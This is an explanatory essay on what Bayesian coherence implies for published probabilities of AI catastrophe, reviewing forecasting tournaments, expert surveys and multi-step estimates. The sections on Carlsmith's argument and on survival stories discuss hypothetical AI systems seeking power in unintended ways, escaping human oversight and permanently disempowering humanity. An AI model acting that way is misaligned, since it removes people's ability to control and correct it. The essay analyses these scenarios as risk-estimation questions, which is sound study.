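# What Bayesian coherence constrains in estimating AI catastrophe risk

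## Degrees of belief and the published estimates of AI catastrophe

Researchers and forecasters regularly publish probabilities that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. These range from far below 1% to above 90%. Such a figure is informally called p(doom), but its meaning varies with the speaker. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, typically take it to mean the probability of human extinction within the twenty-first century. Others use it for the probability of any existential catastrophe, which also includes futures where people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse condition. Some speakers don't specify a time frame.

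A p(doom) is a person's degree of belief that AI will cause a catastrophe. Nobody can calculate it by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, because there are none. Bayesian epistemology is the study of how degrees of belief should fit together and how they should change with new evidence. Its rules are exact, but it is much less clear how far they narrow down an estimate such as "10% by 2100", since they mostly connect a person's beliefs with one another and leave open where that person should start.

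### Credences and the rules for them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept, one for credences held at the same time and one for how credences change over time.

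The norm for credences at a single time is that they should obey the probability axioms. A partition divides the possibilities into cases that exclude one another and together cover everything. Credences are coherent if no case in the partition has a negative credence, the credences in all the cases add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the cases where it is true. To be coherent, a person who gives 5% to AI causing human extinction this century must give 95% to its not doing so.

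The best-known argument for the axioms is about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition A and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay for a $100 bet in proportion to their credence. They will pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if A is true, and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if A is false. Exactly one of the bets wins, so they spend $105 to get back $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. People who dislike gambling may refuse the bets, and some philosophers think losing money is the wrong kind of reason for a rule about belief. Another argument is based on accuracy. Score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If A is true, the credences 0.75 and 0.30 have a total error of 0.1525, while the coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 has 0.1513. If A is false, the totals are 1.0525 and 1.0513. The coherent pair is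 more accurate in both cases, and for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

The norm for change needs the idea of a conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the share of E's probability that falls on cases where H is also true:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Conditionalization is the rule that on learning E, and nothing more, a person's new credence in H should equal their old credence in H given E. The person sets the probability of every case that E rules out to zero, then multiplies the probabilities of the remaining cases by a common factor so that they add up to 1. If one remaining case was twice as probable as another before, it still is afterwards, because E is true in both and so E alone gives no reason to change their relative probabilities.

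For most purposes it is easier to work in odds, the probability of a proposition divided by the probability of its negation. Since P(H and E) equals P(E | H) × P(H), the definition above can be rewritten as Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same holds for the negation of H. Dividing the one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

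The last factor is the prior odds, which correspond to the credence held before seeing the evidence (the prior). The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Their product is the posterior odds, which correspond to the credence held after seeing the evidence (the posterior).

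In an example with invented numbers, a person has a credence of 10% in some AI catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. A laboratory then reports a worrying test result. The person thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The posterior odds are 2 to 9, and the new credence is 2/11, or about 18%. Counting gives the same answer. In 1,000 imagined worlds, the catastrophe is coming in 100, and the report appears in 60 of those and in 270 of the other 900. Catastrophe therefore follows in 60 of the 330 worlds with a report. The 60% and the 30% are also this person's credences, and another coherent person could have different ones.

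The arguments for conditionalization resemble those for the axioms. If someone plans to respond to E with a credence in H lower than their present credence in H given E, a bookmaker who knows the plan can sell them a bet on H now, to be called off if E doesn't occur, and buy it back at a lower price if E does. A small side bet on E then guarantees that the person loses money either way. If the planned credence is higher, the bookmaker buys the bet first and sells it back later. Conditionalizing is also the plan with the best expected future accuracy, judged by the person's present credences.

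### Coherence, reasonable priors and accuracy

Critics and defenders of a p(doom) often switch between asking whether it is coherent with the person's other credences, whether it starts from a reasonable prior, and whether it is accurate. A person's credences can be coherent and still fail badly on the other two criteria. For example, someone who in 2022 gave a 99% probability to AI killing everyone by the end of 2025, and 1% to it not doing so, had coherent credences in those two outcomes.

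The accuracy argument does not change this. It shows that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth, but not that all coherent credences are close to the truth. If A is true, a coherent person who gave it 1% has a total error of about 1.96 on the scale used above, while the incoherent person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 has a total error of 0.15.

Bayesians disagree about which priors are reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require priors to satisfy a further condition, usually some version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish. The disagreement matters because coherence and conditionalization often fail to settle even whether a credence should rise or fall. In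 the encyclopedia's example, a hundred ravens are observed on a field trip and all are black. Some coherent priors then make the next raven more likely to be black, and others make it less likely. Similarly, two people can draw black balls from a bag and change their credences in opposite directions without either breaking a Bayesian rule. Someone who is sure that the bag began with a hundred black balls and a hundred white ones, and who draws without replacement, becomes less confident with each black ball that the next will be black, while someone who suspects that all the balls are the same colour becomes more confident.

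Accuracy depends on the world as well as on the believer. Someone who gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six has made no mistake if it does. A credence of 3% in a one-off event is compatible with the event happening or not, so a single outcome is little evidence of how good the forecast was. Forecasters therefore build up track records over many questions, but no such record is possible for human extinction.

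### Where the published figures come from

The most elaborate attempt to collect figures of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The forecasts are old by the standards of AI, having closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants. About half were experts in fields such as AI, biological risk and nuclear weapons. The others were "superforecasters", people with an established record of accurate short-run forecasts about geopolitics and economics. The expert medians for AI are based on only about 30 people.

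Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had concluded. At each stage they could revise their forecasts and had to write down their reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other.

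Paying people for accuracy about the year 2100 is awkward, and paying them for accuracy about extinction is impossible. The tournament used "reciprocal scoring" instead for questions beyond 2030: participants predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best scored highest. The hope is that people who work hard at finding the right answer will also be good at predicting where others who work hard will end up. Hadshar notes that the best scorers gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. But that top fifth was five people, and nobody knows whether skill at this kind of scoring carries over to accuracy about the distant future. (According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting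 tournament?*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the short-run questions that have since resolved, and accuracy was unrelated to views on long-run risk.)

The estimates also call for caution because of who took part and how the organisers put the questions. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, against 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, against about a fifth of the superforecasters. The readers also cited a companion survey of the general public, in which the median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the researchers asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely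 events. An institute employee reasonably expected the effect to be smaller for people used to thinking in probabilities, but how much smaller was unknown.

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions every month. The ninth wave, open from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with catastrophe. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the main question was about AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and forecasters answered it under set scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The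 experts' medians are therefore conditional credences in catastrophe, one given slow progress and another given rapid progress.

People who work on the problem give much higher estimates. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers surveyed attendees on the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people allowed the organisers to publish their answers, collected in February 2026. The mean is well above the median because nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. People who work on the problem have mostly chosen their careers because they think the risk is serious, so although the survey is a fair guide to their opinions, it is a poor guide to those of AI researchers generally.

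Two other exercises help show how much the wording of the event matters. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed, a "concerned" group of experts and a "sceptical" group made up mainly of superforecasters, and asked both groups about an existential catastrophe caused by AI. In 2026, a team including researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland published a Delphi study, in which experts answer in successive rounds and see the group's earlier answers. The panel of 272 (MIT, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*) judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Its threshold for "catastrophic" was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026).

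In the table below, the tournament's medians are from Hadshar. Its quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of answers, are from AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. That essay treats all such forecasts as guesses.

| Event | Deadline | Group | Date | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Median 3%; quartiles 0.25% and 12% |
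| The same | 2100 | Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Median 0.38%; upper quartile 1% |
| AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Median 12% |
| The same | 2100 | Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Median 2.13% |
| The same, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2100 | Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | May–June 2026 | Median 2% |
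| The same, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 2100 | Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | May–June 2026 | Median 10% |
| One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | May–June 2026 | Median 62% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 22 participants picked for their disagreement | Published 2024 | Concerned group 20%; sceptical group 0.12% |
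| Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Median 25%; mean 34.1%; range 5% to 95% |
| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or collapse of democracy, judged separately for 24 AI risks | Five years | 272 experts in the Delphi study | Published 2026 | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

### Why the figures do not line up

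In the last column, the 3% from 2022 is for extinction, while the 10% from 2026 is for a disaster that more than seven billion people might survive, so the two figures don't show that expert worry increased. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for the lesser disaster, four times their figure for extinction. Estimates also depend on the deadline. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The last is 3,800 times the first, so a "superforecaster estimate" is ambiguous without a date.

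Even when the event and deadline match, the panel's 10% is conditional on rapid progress, while the tournament's 12% is unconditional. To remove the condition, a forecaster needs a credence in each scenario. Suppose a person accepts both of the panel's medians for 2100, gives rapid progress a probability of 30%, and treats slow progress as the only alternative. Their overall credence in the catastrophe is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. No choice of weights takes the result above 10%, so by this rough calculation the 2026 panel's estimate is lower than that of the AI experts of 2022. This does not show that anyone became less worried, because the calculation omits scenarios between slow and rapid progress, and the two groups consist of different experts recruited in different ways.

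The safety leaders' 25% is even harder to interpret. Their question did not mention AI, although most respondents probably had mainly AI in mind. It also included "permanent disempowerment", which respondents understood in different ways. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. In the adversarial collaboration, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that leaves the world economy or the human population tiny for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems run a booming economy and people live on with no say in it would count as permanent disempowerment in the survey of safety leaders, but not as an existential catastrophe in the collaboration. The strict definition also shows in the collaboration's estimates,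 where the concerned group gave 20% to existential catastrophe by 2100 but 32% to the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period.

Differences in wording do not explain all of the spread. The two sides in the collaboration answered the same question, about the same event and deadline, and after long discussion their figures still differed by a factor of more than 150. The organisers had picked them because they disagreed, so that factor overstates the division among informed people in general. In the tournament, whose participants were not chosen for disagreement, the experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' median. The AI experts also differed widely among themselves: a quarter gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

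## What the probability axioms rule out within one person's forecasts

The probability axioms limit which forecasts one person can coherently hold at the same time, but not how far two people may disagree. Anyone who publishes several probabilities can check them against the table below, which uses invented examples.

| Check | What coherence requires | A set of forecasts that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
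| Complete list | Outcomes that exclude one another and cover everything add up to 100% | Extinction 10%, a lesser catastrophe 20%, no catastrophe 80% |
| Inclusion | An event is no likelier than a wider event that includes it | Extinction 5%, death of at least a tenth of humanity 3% |
| Deadline | The risk by an early date is no higher than the risk by a later one | 4% by 2030, 3% by 2100 |
| Either cause | The chance of at least one of two events is no lower than that of the likelier one and no higher than their sum | Extinction by AI 3%, by a pandemic 1%, by either 6% |
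| Joint event | The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A | Human-level AI 50%, catastrophe if it arrives 20%, catastrophe overall 5% (it must be at least 10%) |
| Weighted sum | The total risk is the sum of the conditional risks, each multiplied by the probability of its condition | Rapid progress 40%, risk if rapid 20%, risk if not 5%, total 25% (it must be 11%) |

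Forecasters who build an estimate from a series of steps use the joint-event rule repeatedly. The weighted sum also provides a quick test. If the conditional risks are 20% and 5%, the total must lie between them, so a total of 25% is wrong.

The inclusion check only works if one event contains the other. In the 2022 tournament, the lesser disaster was AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. A slow extinction through falling birth rates might never meet that condition, so a forecaster who mainly feared this kind of extinction could coherently consider extinction more likely than the lesser disaster. When a set of forecasts fails the check, the axioms don't determine which number is wrong. Someone with 5% for extinction and 3% for the wider catastrophe can raise the 3%, lower the 5%, or do both.

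### Spreading a risk over the years

Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives 10% to an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100. The yearly hazard is the probability of the catastrophe in a given year, provided that it hasn't happened before. If the hazard h is the same every year, the chance of getting through all 74 years is (1 − h)^74, and this has to equal 90%:

h = 1 − 0.9^(1/74) ≈ 0.14%

The risk by the end of 2030 is then 1 − (1 − h)^4, or about 0.6%, and the risk by the end of 2050 is about 3.4%.

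A person who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% by 2030 is coherent, because 3% is less than 10%. But these forecasts imply an average hazard of about 0.76% a year up to 2030 and about 0.11% a year after that, which is about a seventh of the earlier level. The person should give a reason for this drop, for example that the first very powerful systems will be the most dangerous.

The tournament's medians for extinction imply hazards that vary much more than this. The AI experts gave 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. That works out at an annual hazard of roughly 0.0025% up to 2030, 0.054% from then until 2050, and 0.039% for the rest of the century. For the superforecasters the annual hazard keeps rising, from about 0.0015% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.007% after 2050. These hazards are rough, because the median forecaster for one date need not be the median forecaster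 for another. Still, the groups seem to have disagreed about when the danger is greatest as well as how great it is.

### Incoherent answers in surveys

The most direct check of whether individuals' forecasts are coherent comes from a study about economics. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast quantities such as US economic growth. Participants gave an overall forecast and forecasts conditional on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Because the study treated these scenarios as exhaustive, each person's overall forecast had to lie between their lowest and highest conditional forecasts to be coherent.

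The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026, emailed the economists, AI professionals and superforecasters whose answers failed this check or certain looser ones, and invited them to revise. It then dropped the answers that were still out of range. On growth, this removed the answers of five economists, five AI professionals and three superforecasters. It also removed those of 140 of the 401 members of the public, who had no chance to revise. The group medians hardly changed.

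Surveys about catastrophe usually ask each person only one version of a question, so they can rarely show that one person's answers contradict each other. But if the organisers assign the versions at random, the groups should hold much the same beliefs, and a large gap between their answers means that the wording made a difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the biggest survey of this kind, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published in six leading AI venues and made up about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted.

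Of these, 1,714 forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 forecast when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. On most readings an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The probability for occupations should then be at least as high as the probability for tasks at every date, yet it took 69 years longer to reach 50%. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years.

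Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so the answers to it are conditional forecasts. This difference could explain part of the gap without any incoherence, but it could explain all of it only if respondents thought a major disruption quite likely. The question about occupations also came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have been thinking of the actual adoption of AI, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible.

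Whether respondents were asked for years or for probabilities also had a large effect on their forecasts. Half of them named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A coherent person has a single curve of probability against time, and answers in either format are points on it. But the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities.

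The same survey asked about extinction in several ways:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
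| The long-run impact of AI that can do every task, assuming it will exist, is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, or about 2.7 standard errors. The 2022 survey also found a higher mean for loss of control, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. A more specific story can seem more probable because it supplies a mechanism.

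Each respondent saw at most one of the first three questions in the table, but everyone saw the last. If each person had given extinction or disempowerment a probability no higher than that of an extremely bad outcome, the means would be in the same order, apart from sampling error. Instead, the mean was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment and 9% for an extremely bad outcome. A respondent could avoid the contradiction by holding that permanent disempowerment is not extremely bad, or that AI is more likely to destroy humanity if it never learns to do every task. Unless many respondents held one of these unusual views, a good number of them gave incoherent answers in a single sitting. The format may partly explain this, since respondents had to answer the last question by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

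Wording had an even larger effect in the Forecasting Research Institute's companion survey of the public. When asked for percentages, 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% to human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% to extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw ten reference probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their medians were 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

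The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to drift towards the first number that comes to mind. The form "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind, while people seldom use percentages below 1%. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows how much each change contributed. In both formats, the median for AI is below the median for all causes, so the medians pass the inclusion check, and someone who looked at only one set of answers would have found nothing wrong.

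Sometimes the error is in how a forecast is reported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of how AI had developed. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and titotal showed in a separate post how much the two can differ.

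An expert might have a credence of 23% in rapid progress, and think that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if progress is not. The expert's best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If the expert also puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it, their total risk should be 3.8%. Anyone who mistook the 36% for the expert's credence would calculate 4.9% and wrongly conclude that the expert was incoherent. The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, since it can score a prediction about them, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The institute corrected the report, but at least one panellist had misread the question in the same way, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

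### Incoherent beliefs or no settled belief

Coherence is a standard for credences, so it applies to survey answers only if they express credences people actually hold. Many respondents may instead produce a number on the spot. To borrow an example from titotal, most people could estimate the population of Tanzania without having had a figure in mind beforehand.

Showing people both of their answers could help distinguish a slip from the lack of a settled credence. Someone with a settled credence can usually tell which answer was the slip, whereas someone without one has no basis for choosing. Nobody appears to have tried this with the percentage and odds answers, but a 600,000-fold drop is hard to square with any settled belief, because a person who thought AI had a 1 in 50 chance of killing everyone would surely notice the mistake on writing "1 in 30 million".

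The researchers in the AI Impacts survey are a harder case. Only 10.3% of them said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. But the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures. If the answers were careless and shrank on reflection, those people would be expected to give lower figures. Still, the median may have stayed constant only because respondents habitually write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". titotal imagines a man who, out of modesty about his knowledge, gives a 5% chance to a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

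People with no settled credence aren't irrational for failing a coherence check, but the probability they state is also a poor guide to what they would believe after some thought. The checks are more useful for helping them form a credence than for evaluating one. Someone who states a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 can work out what that implies for 2030, or for a world where AI progress is slow, and use the results to check the 10%.

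### Coherence at 0.01% and at 99%

A person can pass every check and still hold almost any view of the risk. A sceptic might give rapid progress a probability of 20%, and put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.03% if progress is rapid and 0.005% if it is not, for a total of 0.01%. A pessimist might give rapid progress 90%, with risks of 99.5% and 94.5%, for a total of 99%. The sceptic might also put catastrophe by 2030 at 0.0001% and extinction by 2100 at 0.001%, while the pessimist puts them at 40% and 95%. Each person's numbers are consistent with one another, although the two people's odds of catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of nearly a million. If either is being unreasonable, the fault must lie in their starting point or in how they handle evidence.

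### Bets that nobody could collect

The argument that incoherent people can be made to lose money is harder to apply to extinction. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to human extinction by 2100 and 90% to its not happening. To guarantee that they lose money, a bookmaker has to sell them a $100 bet on each outcome, for $20 and $90. But no sensible person would pay $20 for the bet on extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. The bookmaker therefore can't guarantee a loss, even though the person's probabilities add up to 110%.

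Paying in advance solves part of the problem. A sceptic can give the believer money now, and the believer repays it with a premium if humanity is still here at the deadline. If the believer's credence in extinction by 2100 is 10%, $100 now is a fair exchange for about $111 then, ignoring interest. But over 74 years, interest of only 2% a year turns $100 into more than $430, so the terms someone accepts would depend mostly on how they value money over time and very little on their credence.

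The difficulty doesn't affect every AI catastrophe. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could still settle bets, though there might be no banks or courts to enforce them. Defenders of the betting argument also reply that nobody has to place the bets, since they only serve to show an inconsistency in how a person values things. But for this reply to work for extinction, there would have to be a prize that is still worth having when everyone is dead, and it is hard to think of one.

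The argument from accuracy avoids this problem because nobody has to be alive to work out the score. The coherent pair 15% and 85% is closer to the truth than 20% and 90% whether or not humanity dies out. Accuracy matters now, even if nobody lives to learn the answer, because people already use these credences to decide how much to spend on prevention.

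## Estimates built by multiplying steps

It is hard to judge the chance of "AI catastrophe by 2100" in one go, so many forecasters split it into steps. They estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. This is the joint-event rule used repeatedly, and mathematicians call it the chain rule. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

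By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side is P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)], which cancels to P(A and B and C). The identity holds for any events, in any order.

Some forecasters apply the rule by listing the steps a catastrophe requires and multiplying the chances that each happens. Others list the ways humanity could survive and multiply the chances that each fails.

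### A catastrophe in six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, lists steps towards a catastrophe by 2070. It deals with what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith worries that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and that people will permanently lose control.

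| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
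| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put the fifth premise at only 40% because $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the defeat of humanity. He didn't go lower because a world that had already let AI do that much damage would be in serious trouble.

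He rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence in the first premise, that APS systems are coming, cannot explain the whole increase, because even certainty about it would raise the product only to 7.9%. He must also have raised his credence in other premises, or his allowance for other scenarios.

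As a check, Carlsmith also divided the argument into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. This product should be at least as high as the first, because the shorter argument drops the condition about incentives and so covers more scenarios. It is half a percentage point lower, but Carlsmith regarded differences of that size as noise.

### Four ways to survive

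Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

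They compare the calculation to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, and only four tails in a row mean destruction. To find the probability of destruction, a forecaster estimates how likely each story is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four numbers. The paper gives these examples, in which every credence in a survival story assumes that the stories to its left have failed:

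| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

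The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, so their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 9^4, or 6,561. The optimist's estimate of the chance of survival is only about three times higher (99.99% against 34.39%). Cappelen and his co-authors mistakenly write that it is 6,561 times higher. The paper also miscalculates the risk for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story between 5% and 25%. It puts the risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75^4).

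These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and "destroyed" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude from their calculations that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, that leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, this person needs at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. Cappelen and colleagues consider such confidence hard to justify because they see serious problems with every story.

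In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that Cappelen and colleagues' case against alignment doesn't rule out high confidence in it. They argue, for example, that companies will build AI workers to serve some people's interests over others', which will bring AI into conflict with humans. Svarc points out that nation-states also favour some people and fight others, and that this alone is little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that power helps with almost any goal. In Svarc's view, they would need to show something much stronger, that seeking power to the point of destroying humanity is the best strategy for a wide range of goals.

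Svarc also criticises their evidence on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's ratings of its outputs, because about half of the nearly 100 alignment failures on the list they cite are older than the method. His objections don't show that alignment is likely to succeed, but they matter for the total, because someone who gives alignment a 90% chance of success and each of the other stories 50% gets a risk of only 1.25%.

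Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes the reversal because she thinks that starting from the assumption that AI will destroy humanity helps people divide up the ways humanity might be saved. This may well help people imagine those ways, but a coherent person who considers the same possibilities must reach the same probability of catastrophe whether they start by assuming destruction or survival.

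### When the products are bounds

Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that a forecaster who lists survival stories will probably miss some and so overestimate the risk, while one who lists routes to catastrophe will probably miss some of those and so underestimate it. Dung therefore treats a survival-story estimate as an upper bound and an estimate like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, and recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

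Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, where none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a limiting case of oversight. But they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and in Dung's scenario people might have no control over the systems. Someone who considers only human overseers when estimating the chance of oversight will leave this scenario out, even if the definition is stretched to include it.

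An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all for anything not on the list. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add "other survival stories" to their four. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential risk into outcomes that involve a specified AI catastrophe and a catch-all for those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power, but it gives no numbers for either.

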